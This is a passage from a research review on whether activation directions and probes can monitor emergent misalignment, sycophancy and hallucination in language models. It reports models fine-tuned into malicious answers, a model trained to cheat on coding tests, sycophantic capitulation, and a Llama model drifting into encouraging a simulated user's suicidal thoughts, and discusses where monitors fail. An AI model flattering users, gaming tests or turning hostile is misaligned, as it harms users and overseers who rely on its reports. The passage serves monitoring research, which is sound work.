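The directions changed as well. In the Olmo model, the medical and financial directions had an average cosine of 0.77 across layers, close to the values that Soligo and colleagues reported. The insecure-code direction had a cosine of −0.04 with the medical direction and 0.18 with the financial direction. In a Qwen model, the medical direction had a cosine of 0.80 with the aesthetic direction, but only 0.46 with the direction from the same medical advice written as code and −0.12 with the direction from the aesthetic preferences written as code.

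Without ablation, the Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. Ablating an unrelated direction should have made little difference, so the insecure-code direction seems to affect misalignment in the medical model. But if the two models shared a misalignment direction, ablating it should have lowered the rate.

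A shared direction could still exist if the insecure-code direction measures misalignment poorly. Models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, and judges generally don't count those answers as misaligned. The misaligned answers would then contain less code than the aligned ones, so subtracting the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones would give a direction that mixes malice with the absence of code.

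Two directions can contain the same amount of malice and still have a low cosine if one also reflects the absence of code. Suppose the first coordinate stands for malice and the second for the absence of code. If the advice-trained model's direction is (1, 0) and the code-trained model's is (1, 5), their cosine is 1/√26, or about 0.2. Researchers could test this explanation by recomputing the code-trained model's direction from answers that contain no code. Even if the explanation is right, the existing direction would be a poor monitor for malice, because a reading along (1, 5) would mostly reflect whether the answer contains code.

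### Random tokens and paraphrases

Li and colleagues also tested whether the misalignment direction predicts behaviour when the meaning of the prompt stays nearly constant. This is their most relevant experiment for a monitor, because neither the topic nor an instruction can predict much of the behaviour.

They sampled 200 perturbations of the eight questions from Betley and colleagues' study, made by appending one or a few random tokens. They drew 30 answers to each perturbed prompt from the misaligned model, had GPT-5.4-mini score the answers for evilness, and averaged the scores. The random tokens had a surprisingly large effect. Across perturbations of the same question, the average scores had a spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Some of this spread must be sampling noise, because each average comes from only 30 answers. In a second version, they used 100 paraphrases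 of the questions instead of random tokens.

They compared three predictors, all using activations averaged over the response. The first was distance from the training data, and the second was the projection on the misalignment direction. The third was a trained probe, a direction they fitted by ridge regression (linear regression that penalises large weights) to predict the evilness scores of the misaligned model's answers to the 822 chatbot prompts. For each question, they sorted the perturbations into 20 bins by each predictor's value and correlated the bins with their average evilness. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over the eight questions.

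| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
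| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Distance predicted well across different prompts but was nearly useless here. The average correlation was 0.26 for the misalignment direction and 0.49 for the fitted one. The misalignment direction's correlation also varied widely within the same Qwen3.5 model, from 0.69 for random tokens to 0.15 for paraphrases. An operator who had validated it on one kind of variation would have been badly misled about the other.

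Each correlation is computed from a small number of bins. If the readings were unrelated to evilness and every bin were filled, the average correlation over eight questions would have a standard error of roughly 0.08. The values of −0.06 and 0.15 are therefore compatible with no relationship. All six correlations for the fitted direction are well above what chance would produce.

Li and colleagues extracted the misalignment direction from the fine-tuned model, but fitted their own direction to activations from the model before fine-tuning. They also used graded scores to fit it, whereas the misalignment direction comes from subtracting the averages of two groups of answers. Either difference could explain the fitted direction's advantage. The advantage still shows that the activations contain more information about evilness than the misalignment direction captures.

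All these correlations are over bin averages, so even the 0.75 would be lower, perhaps much lower, for single answers.

### An evil persona or ordinary generalisation

Li and colleagues then compared emergent misalignment with prompted evil behavior. They made each of four models evil in three ways: by fine-tuning it on insecure code, by giving the original model an evil system prompt, and by showing the original model eight examples of evil answers. On 2,000 unfiltered chatbot prompts, the fine-tuned models were less evil on prompts further from the insecure code, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.86. The average correlation was −0.08 with the evil system prompt and 0.43 with the examples.

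They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona, and that researchers should study it in relation to the training data. However, the averages combine very different results from individual models. With the evil system prompt, the correlation was 0.69 for the Gemma model but −0.66 for the Olmo model. Olmo's correlation was about the same after fine-tuning (−0.65), so for that model at least, this test doesn't distinguish instructed from uninstructed evil.

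The pattern is also compatible with a persona that appears only in some contexts. A model trained on harmful answers to one kind of prompt could learn to adopt a malicious character on similar prompts and behave normally on others. Evilness would then decline with distance from the training data, even though the character was the same each time it appeared. Kwon and colleagues' inoculated models behave somewhat like this, turning malicious under system prompts that produce activations similar to those from training. By contrast, an evil system prompt applies equally to every question, so its effect has no particular reason to depend on distance from a dataset the model was never trained on.

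In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to the persona explanation. They argue that a change in activations after fine-tuning results from the misalignment rather than causing it, so calling the change a persona explains little.

The best reply comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which extracted a persona structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B process the same text twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured this difference.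 The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The rate of misaligned answers was 0 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent in the same run without the removal. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. The subspace is unlikely to be just a result of the misalignment, because it exists before fine-tuning and removing it prevents the misalignment.

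This evidence comes from one independent researcher's work on one model. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented broad misalignment by blocking the harmful training altogether.

Nadaf's result and the low cosines can both be right, because two models may use the same four-dimensional subspace and still have misalignment directions at right angles within it. Emergent misalignment could therefore have a common structure that a single direction doesn't capture. For monitoring, the evidence favours Li and colleagues, since a direction taken from one misaligned model is not a dependable measure of misalignment in a model trained on data in another format.

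### Persona features in misaligned models

Wang and colleagues broke activations into many features instead of subtracting two averages. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o, then looked for the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

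The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

The increase in the toxic persona feature, averaged over 44 test prompts, perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across all the fine-tuning subjects examined. It did so even for models trained on insecure code, which otherwise had the most unusual mix of active features. The insecure-code models were more likely to express a desire for control, while the advice-trained models were more likely to give users harmful advice. Different datasets may therefore produce different mixtures of features with one feature in common. This would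 be consistent with both the shared misalignment and the low cosines between whole directions.

The feature's activity rose substantially before misaligned answers appeared, when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad and the models still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once bad answers made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0 per cent on the same test but was more deceptive in other ways.

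This is evidence about models, not individual responses. If harmful fine-tuning doubled the feature's activity on every answer, including the harmless ones, a developer could use the feature to identify the misaligned model without error, but not to find which of its answers were misaligned. The feature would still be valuable for deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model.

No single feature covers all harmful behaviour either. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase them. Monitoring only the toxic persona feature could therefore miss a model that harms users by calmly giving them bad information.

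Harmful fine-tuning also weakens features associated with good behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activity fell more than any other feature's. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, just before the answer begins, where a pre-response reading would be taken. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model the researchers tested.

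Steering the original model away from many of these protective features caused much less misalignment. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the toxic features drive misalignment, while the assistant features guard against it. If so, a model with a weak assistant signal is less protected but won't necessarily be hostile.

### Drift away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues studied a related signal, the projection on the Assistant Axis, in models not fine-tuned to be harmful. The drift described earlier, in conversations without a system prompt, appeared in all three models they tested and with each of three other models playing the user.

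Emotional disclosures, questions about the model's own nature and requests to write in a particular voice all caused drift. The user's latest message predicted the reading well but explained only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the reading had moved since the previous turn. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. This is some evidence against the idea that readings work because a character persists once established, although the user's messages also depend on what came earlier.

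In one case study, a simulated user in distress talked to Llama 3.3 70B. The model drifted steadily away from its assistant persona and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. A monitor should catch this kind of unprompted harm, and the activation reading did move before it happened. But one conversation isn't enough to tell how often similar drift ends harmlessly.

To measure the relationship between drift and harm, Lu and colleagues ran a larger experiment with two-turn conversations. They combined system prompts for 275 roles with 10 unrelated questions to make 2,750 first turns. They followed each first turn with 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, each in a separate second turn, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer. Models gave harmful answers more often after first turns that were further from the assistant, with correlations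 of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. The first turn's reading therefore explained 15 to 27 per cent of the variance in the harmful-answer rate.

These first turns contained role prompts, so the experiment doesn't test drift that arises without instructions. The harm also came from the model supplying something dangerous that the user had requested, rather than from unprompted hostility toward the user.

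The correlation is also with a rate over 440 answers, and it would be smaller for a single answer. Suppose the average harmful-answer rate is 10 per cent and the rates vary between first turns with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single answer, scored as 1 if harmful and 0 otherwise, has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. If the correlation with the rate is 0.5, the correlation with whether a single answer is harmful is 0.5 × 0.1/0.3, or about 0.17.

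Distance from the assistant also doesn't show which other character the model has moved toward. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from assistant and roleplay activations and treats it only as a measurement scale, not as the only correct assistant direction. A reading near the assistant end is more informative, because first turns with such readings very rarely led to harmful answers. The axis might therefore work better for deciding which conversations need no further checks than for identifying hostile ones. Adding a projection onto the evil direction might distinguish the demon from the angel.

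Lu and colleagues turned the reading into a safeguard called activation capping. If v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection they allow, they change the activation as follows:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

The formula raises any projection below τ to exactly τ and leaves higher ones unchanged, because the minimum is then zero. Applying it at several layers of the Qwen and Llama models cut harmful answers to jailbreak prompts by nearly 60 per cent without reducing performance on tests of ability.

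The value of τ that worked best was close to the average projection of an ordinary assistant answer. If those projections are spread evenly around their average, about half of ordinary answers fall below τ. That is acceptable for a correction that does little damage when it isn't needed, but an alarm with the same threshold would wrongly flag all of those answers.

Capping also doesn't work on every behaviour that accompanies drift. In *Social Priors* (2026), fine-tuning a model on different descriptions of AI users moved it away from the assistant. Capping this drift did not change how much the model endorsed the description it had learned, so the drift had not caused the endorsement.

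### Predicting individual misaligned answers

Hu and colleagues came closer to flagging individual responses. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Qwen3-32B associated with emergent misalignment. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability, to predict from those features whether the model's answer would be misaligned, before the model had produced any of it.

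The classifier was trained on 100 questions and tested on another 100, half of which had drawn misaligned answers. It was right on 75 per cent of the test questions with 10 features and on 80 per cent with 50 features, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the test set is too small to show whether the extra features helped. With 50 features, the classifier was right on 94 per cent of the training questions, so it had partly memorised them.

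The classifier does predict uninstructed behaviour, and it labels each answer separately instead of averaging over many. But it uses only activations from before the answer, so it may simply have learned which questions tend to draw misaligned answers. Hu and colleagues did not compare it with a classifier given only the question text, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the activations add.

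## Sycophantic responses

Ordinary language models are often sycophantic, so researchers can study unprompted sycophancy without fine-tuning a model on harmful data. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma-3-4B switched from a correct factual answer to a wrong one 41 per cent of the time when the user replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" But giving up a correct answer is only one of the behaviours called sycophancy, and a direction in a model's activations that detects one may not detect the others.

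### Capitulation, agreement and praise

Capitulation means giving up a correct answer because the user objected. Opinion agreement means endorsing whatever view the user holds. Praise means overstating the quality of users' questions or work.

These behaviours don't reliably go together. *PARROT* (2025) notes that correlations between Syco-bench's tests for behaviours such as taking the user's side and mirroring the user's views were below 0.3. The three modes of sycophancy in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) had nearly the same capitulation scores (0.93 to 0.95), but their flattery scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.82.

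Whether a model gives in to pushback depends on what the user says. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models with objections that asserted the opposite answer and objections that only expressed doubt. The models' rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. The paper also warns that the usual measure, the share of answers that change under pushback, counts a model that corrects a mistake the same as one that abandons a correct answer.

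Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for the same separation in the activations. They gave models simple arithmetic and factual questions with a user's claim about the answer, using only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Repeating a false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, counted as sycophantic agreement, and repeating a true one as genuine agreement. To create examples of praise, they added sentences such as "That was such an insightful question" to the responses. They computed a direction for each behaviour as the difference between average activations at the end of the sentence, when the text already contained the behaviour.

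In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, so the activations there distinguished agreement from disagreement but not true claims from false ones. By layer 25, the cosine was about 0.07. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement at every layer. The pattern was similar in four other models. Steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the most affected other behaviour.

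The result for praise is less surprising than the result for agreement, because the researchers wrote the praise themselves. The direction may partly represent stock compliments, although the researchers varied the wording and used neutral phrases with similar grammar as controls.

A flattery direction detects capitulation poorly if it has a low cosine with the agreement direction. Suppose capitulating moves the activations 3 units along the agreement direction, and ordinary variation along any direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The projection onto the agreement direction then separates capitulations from other answers with an AUROC of 0.98. If the flattery direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the agreement direction, the same shift raises the projection onto the flattery direction by only 0.6 units, and the AUROC drops to 0.66.

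The standard sycophancy direction probably mixes praise and agreement, because a model told to please the user can do either or both. The mixture may lean towards praise, since *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites an expert survey in which unwarranted praise was among the behaviours that experts most consistently recognised as sycophantic. Steering can't show the proportions because, as Vennemeyer and colleagues explain, a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour in the mixture, so adding enough of it will increase all of them.

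Politeness can also look like capitulation. In one of Genadi and colleagues' examples, a user objected to Gemma's correct claim that T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. Gemma, steered against sycophancy, replied "You are absolutely correct to question me!", apologised, and then repeated the correct answer. A flattery reading could be high on that response even though the model did not capitulate.

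### Agreeing with true statements

Another weakness of a direction built from agreement is that agreement isn't always sycophantic, because users are often right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct by presenting it with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. If a model agrees that cats are better than dogs and also that dogs are better than cats, its agreement doesn't express a stable opinion. On seven topics the model agreed with both sides more than 60 per cent of the time, and its average agreement on those topics was 93 per cent.

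Buchan took the readings at the last token before the answer. On topics held out from training, the activations at layer 8 predicted whether the model would agree. The AUROC was 0.81, which is fairly good for a reading taken before the response. But the topics included scientific facts, on which the model agreed with fewer than 6 per cent of the false statements and 55 to 100 per cent of the true ones. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from distinguishing true statements such as "the Earth is round" from false ones such as "the Earth is flat", rather than from predicting sycophancy.

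The direction was the difference between the average activations for agreement and disagreement. Steering against it reduced sycophantic agreement by 89 per cent, but also agreement with true statements by 14 per cent. The two kinds of agreement occupied largely different subspaces, but the direction projected almost equally onto both. So the activations contain a distinction that would be useful for monitoring, but projecting them onto this direction loses it.

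The prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation and called for its genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis, but did not include an instruction to agree. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93 per cent to 5 per cent with a neutral prompt, and to 2 per cent with a prompt that cast the model as an expert. An operator could therefore predict most of this sycophancy by reading the prompt.

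### Facts and opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, July 2026) tests whether a reading of a model's activations that works for factual sycophancy also works for opinion sycophancy. It defines factual sycophancy as accepting a false claim after first correcting it, and opinion sycophancy as endorsing the user's opinion after first taking a neutral position.

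Each conversation had two turns. GPT-5-mini wrote the user's opening claim and the assistant's first reply, and the user then pushed back with one of ten phrases, such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the second reply, and GPT-5 judged whether it was sycophantic. The models had no instruction to be sycophantic, but the pushback encouraged it. Gemma's replies were sycophantic in 74 per cent of the factual conversations and 26 per cent of the opinion ones, while Llama's were sycophantic in 34 per cent of the factual conversations and 44 per cent of the opinion ones.

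The researchers trained probes on 1,000 conversations of each subtype, half of them sycophantic, and tested each probe on both subtypes. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over five runs.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
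| Both | Facts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Every probe scored above 0.90 on the subtype it was trained on. On the other subtype, scores fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama. The subtracted directions, which the researchers used for steering, showed the same contrast, with a cosine between the factual and opinion directions of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Whether one direction covers both subtypes therefore depends on the model, and a factual probe's success on both subtypes in Gemma is no reason to expect the same in Llama.

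In Llama, a probe trained on both subtypes did as well on each as a probe trained on that subtype alone. This is possible even when the two directions are almost at right angles. If two directions of equal length have a cosine of −0.11, their sum still captures about two thirds of a shift along either one. The poor transfer therefore comes from the choice of training examples and doesn't rule out a single linear probe for both subtypes.

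These AUROCs are weak evidence of prediction, though. The researchers cut each reply just after it stated a position, then took the activations at the token that ends the assistant's reply. By then the text usually shows whether the reply is sycophantic, for example with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" A control classifier trained only on the replies' word frequencies reached 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions for Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. The activations scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama.

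### A capitulation direction that failed validation

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (September 2026) ran a stricter test on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the second answer, and computed the direction by subtraction.

Each model answered trivia questions and then faced one of four scripted objections: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a report that everyone else disagreed. Without being instructed to give in, Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8 per cent of cases and Llama in 43.1 per cent. Qwen gave in more often to simple doubt than to the emotional appeal, and Llama did the reverse. Both differences were statistically significant, so an operator couldn't rely on one list of risky phrases for both models.

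A model gives up its answers to some questions more readily than others, so a direction computed from all the answers might reflect the topic. To avoid this, the researchers used only questions on which the model gave in to at least one objection and resisted at least one other. For each question, they took the difference between the average activations when the model gave in and when it resisted, then averaged these differences over 48 questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama.

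A first check on 52 Qwen answers gave an inflated AUROC of 0.81 because the direction was computed from the same answers it was tested on. Each answer's activation is part of its own group's average, which pulls the direction towards it. With 1,536 dimensions and only 52 answers, this is enough to separate even randomly labelled groups. When the direction was computed without any of the answers to one question and then used to score those answers, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

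They then applied this cross-validation to the full sample and compared the results with two controls. First, they shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the procedure each time, to see what AUROCs meaningless labels would give. Second, they used the same procedure to find a direction for whether the prompt contained an objection. They had decided in advance to count a capitulation direction as usable only if its cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.70 and at least two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

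Neither model came near 0.70. Qwen's best layer reached 0.582, just above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574, and Llama's reached 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. Qwen's narrow pass is doubtful because 0.582 is the best of 28 layers, whereas the shuffled runs averaged 0.504, which suggests that the researchers did not pick the best layer for each of those. Using all the answers instead of matched questions gave similar results, 0.563 and 0.583.

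The direction for the presence of an objection had an AUROC of 1.000 in both models. This shows that the procedure works, but the test was easy because an objection makes the prompt longer and changes its format. The shuffled labels better indicate the procedure's sensitivity. Aamir and Bin Adil estimate that an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have been well above the thresholds from the shuffled labels, so the study rules out a strong signal of this kind but not a weak one.

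The models always chose their most probable next token, so the prompt fully determined the answer and random sampling can't explain the failure. A perfect predictor could in principle have scored 1 from the prompt alone. The information may be spread over several tokens, or may not lie along one direction. These models are also much smaller than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in Anthropic's monitoring experiment, and a clearer direction could emerge in larger models. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies another possibility, that sycophancy emerges while a reasoning model works towards its answer.

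### Reading and steering in the attention heads

Genadi and colleagues' January 2026 study seems to contradict this result. They trained linear probes to detect capitulation in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, again using pushback without instructing the models to be sycophantic. A probe on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15, and one on its MLP outputs reached 97.3 per cent around layer 10. When they probed each attention head separately, only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy.

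They don't state which token they probed, but the choice of token is probably the main reason for the difference. If the probe had access to the second answer, it could detect an apology or the changed answer itself. Their accuracy was already high in the early layers, which suggests that wording helped. Training the probe could also have helped, since a trained probe can find a signal that subtraction misses. So could the size of their models, which were two to three times larger.

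The strongest evidence for the heads comes from steering. Without steering, Gemma capitulated on 40.7 per cent of its initially correct answers and Llama on 51.7 per cent. Steering the selected heads lowered these rates to 34.4 and 25.0 per cent. Steering the residual stream along the probe's direction gave 41.2 and 44.2 per cent. Random directions applied to the heads gave 45.1 and 42.7 per cent, so the residual-stream result for Llama is about what an arbitrary disturbance would produce.

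The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 164 questions. If so, each model initially answered roughly 85 questions correctly, and each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The head result is therefore convincing for Llama, but the 6-point improvement for Gemma could be due to chance.

Other studies did steer sycophancy through the residual stream. Baez and colleagues changed Gemma-3-12B's sycophancy rate by 64 to 82 percentage points, and Vennemeyer and colleagues also succeeded. Both used directions computed by subtraction, whereas Genadi and colleagues used the weights of a trained probe. The contrast between readable and steerable parts of the model may therefore be due as much to the type of direction as to the residual stream.

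For a monitor, the heads are mainly useful as a possible place to take the reading, because other content in the residual stream could drown out a weak signal. The selected heads attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's objection and the model's own apology. A head that responds to the apology would be useful only after the reply had started, and one that responds to the objection might only detect that the user had objected. Testing the heads before the second answer, with Aamir and Bin Adil's controls, would show which of these applies.

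A truthfulness direction is not a substitute for a sycophancy direction. Genadi and colleagues found that steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction made its answers more accurate but did not make it capitulate less. The truthfulness and sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across attention heads.

### One projection as a predictor

The studies' designs explain much of the variation in their results.

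| Study | Behaviour | When the reading was taken | Direction | What led to the behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreement with false claims, praise | After the behaviour | Subtracted | User's claim; researchers added the praise | AUROC above 0.97 for agreement in middle layers |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in on facts or opinions | After the behaviour | Trained | Pushback | AUROC 0.91 to 0.98 within a subtype |
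| Genadi and colleagues | Capitulation | Not stated | Trained | Pushback | 99.6 per cent accuracy |
| Buchan | Any agreement | Before the answer | Subtracted, for steering | User's opinion and "friend" prompt | AUROC 0.81 |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Capitulation | Before the answer | Subtracted | Pushback | AUROC 0.58 and 0.55 |

Where the timing is known, every result above 0.90 used activations read after the text had already shown the behaviour. Among results from activations read before the answer, the highest is for predicting agreement in general, and the only direct test of predicting capitulation scored close to chance. The models and tasks also differ, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

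A single sycophancy projection is therefore likely to be an unreliable predictor. If it mostly reflects praise, it will miss a model that calmly abandons a correct answer, and if it mostly reflects agreement, it will flag a model that agrees with a user who is right. Building the direction from examples of every behaviour would reduce such misses, but each added behaviour dilutes the rest. For example, a sum of four equally long directions at right angles captures only half of a shift along any one of them. Separate projections for praise, capitulation and opinion agreement avoid this dilution, but each one needs to be validated on each model.

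No published study appears to have tested whether a subtracted sycophancy direction can predict sycophancy on ordinary user messages before the model responds. Most sycophancy research rates whole models, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) points out that such measures aren't designed to detect whether a single unseen response is sycophantic. Its own detector doesn't use activations. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) trains probes on the activations for thousands of user prompts, but these probes predict the model's assumptions about the user, such as whether they want emotional support. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses trained probes to predict sycophancy in individual replies from the first 5 to 10 per cent of each reply.

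The closest test on ordinary text had discouraging results. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model that became more likely to give in to users during preference training. Their subtracted direction classified sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.981. They then applied it to the replies in the model's preference data, which contain little obvious sycophancy. The tokens with the highest readings looked much like those picked out by random directions, and didn't match the replies that a judge model had labelled sycophantic. Automated descriptions of these tokens were mostly about formatting and sentence boundaries. In the model's first eight layers, the direction also responded to the opening words of the replies used to build it.

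This test only partly matches what an operator needs. Other models wrote most of the replies, so the readings show how OLMo's activations respond to their text rather than what OLMo was about to write. The judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1 per cent of the examples, which left few cases to detect, and many of the replies may have answered a first message, so there was no earlier position to give up. Even so, the direction's highest readings on ordinary replies mostly reflected something other than sycophancy, although it had passed a demanding test on sycophantic examples.

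## Hallucinated responses

Hallucination is the easiest of the three traits to study without instructing the model to show it. Models invent facts in reply to ordinary questions, without harmful fine-tuning or pushback from a user, and researchers can check answers to trivia questions automatically. Researchers have therefore often tested whether activations can predict a wrong answer before the model gives it. Nearly all of these tests use trained probes or directions computed from right and wrong answers, and the persona-style hallucination direction may measure something else.

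### Bluffing and not knowing

A model typically hallucinates when it lacks a fact and answers anyway. To find the persona-style direction, researchers take the model's activations on answers that invent details and subtract its activations on answers that admit uncertainty. Because both sets of answers are to the same questions, the model's ignorance of the facts should largely cancel, leaving a direction that mostly reflects whether the model invents details or admits uncertainty.

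A model's ignorance also shows up in its activations. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares prompts that differ only in whether they name a real or a fictional person or place. The model answered confidently in both cases. The researchers then subtracted one prompt's internal state from the other's at layer 28 and translated the difference into words. The real names produced related facts, such as "alternating current" for Tesla and "radioactivity" for Curie, while the fictional names produced only fragments of the names themselves.

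A reading of whether the model knows the answer would predict hallucination much better than a reading of its general readiness to bluff. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and gets all of those right. On the other 30, it bluffs 27 times and admits ignorance 3 times. A reading that perfectly tracks whether the model knows the answer has an AUROC of 0.98 for hallucination. A reading that tracks only general readiness to bluff has an AUROC of 0.5, because it is the same for every question.

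Now suppose a new system prompt makes the model admit ignorance on 24 of the 30 questions and bluff on only 6. The bluffing reading falls, correctly showing that the model has become more honest. The knowledge reading doesn't change, so it flags the 24 honest admissions along with the 6 bluffs, and its AUROC drops to 0.87. In a real model, the readiness to bluff probably varies somewhat between questions, so the bluffing reading would have some predictive value even under a fixed prompt.

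Models sometimes give wrong answers even when they have the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) induces hallucinations on questions whose answers the model has encoded, for example by giving it a persona or by writing the prompt with typos and persuasive framing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asks models to choose between two scientists, then asks separately about the fact that rules out the wrong one and the fact that fits the right one. A configuration labelled Claude-low got both facts right for 76 per cent of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61 per cent of its errors.

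*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that disappear when the question is reworded from errors that recur under any wording. If rewording fixes an error, the model already had access to the knowledge, so a reading of its activations that detects only missing knowledge would not predict the error.

### A direction from right and wrong answers

The study closest in method to persona vectors is *No Answer Needed*, by Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025). They asked six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, tens of thousands of trivia questions and recorded the activation at the last token of each question. They then subtracted the average activation for questions the model got wrong from the average for questions it got right, and scored each question by its projection on the resulting direction. They did not instruct the models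 to hallucinate, and the models always generated the most probable next token, so each model had one fixed answer to each question.

The researchers compared the direction with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier trained on the same trivia questions. The classifier's only input was a numerical representation of the question's text. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

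| Test questions | Direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. An operator who has a record of which questions a model got wrong may therefore not need its activations. The direction transferred much better than the text classifier to new kinds of factual questions, which suggests that the activations contain information about the model's competence that isn't specific to trivia. This advantage did not extend to the maths problems, where no method did well.

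The direction also performed well when computed from only 160 questions, and reached its full accuracy with 2,560. However, directions computed from the smaller question sets were mostly at right angles to one another, so at least some of them probably reflect features that happen to correlate with correct answers in a particular set of questions.

The direction seems to measure confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions even though the prompt called for an answer. The researchers counted those replies as wrong, but the replies scored lower on the direction than actual wrong answers did. An alarm built on this direction would therefore react most strongly when the model admitted it didn't know.

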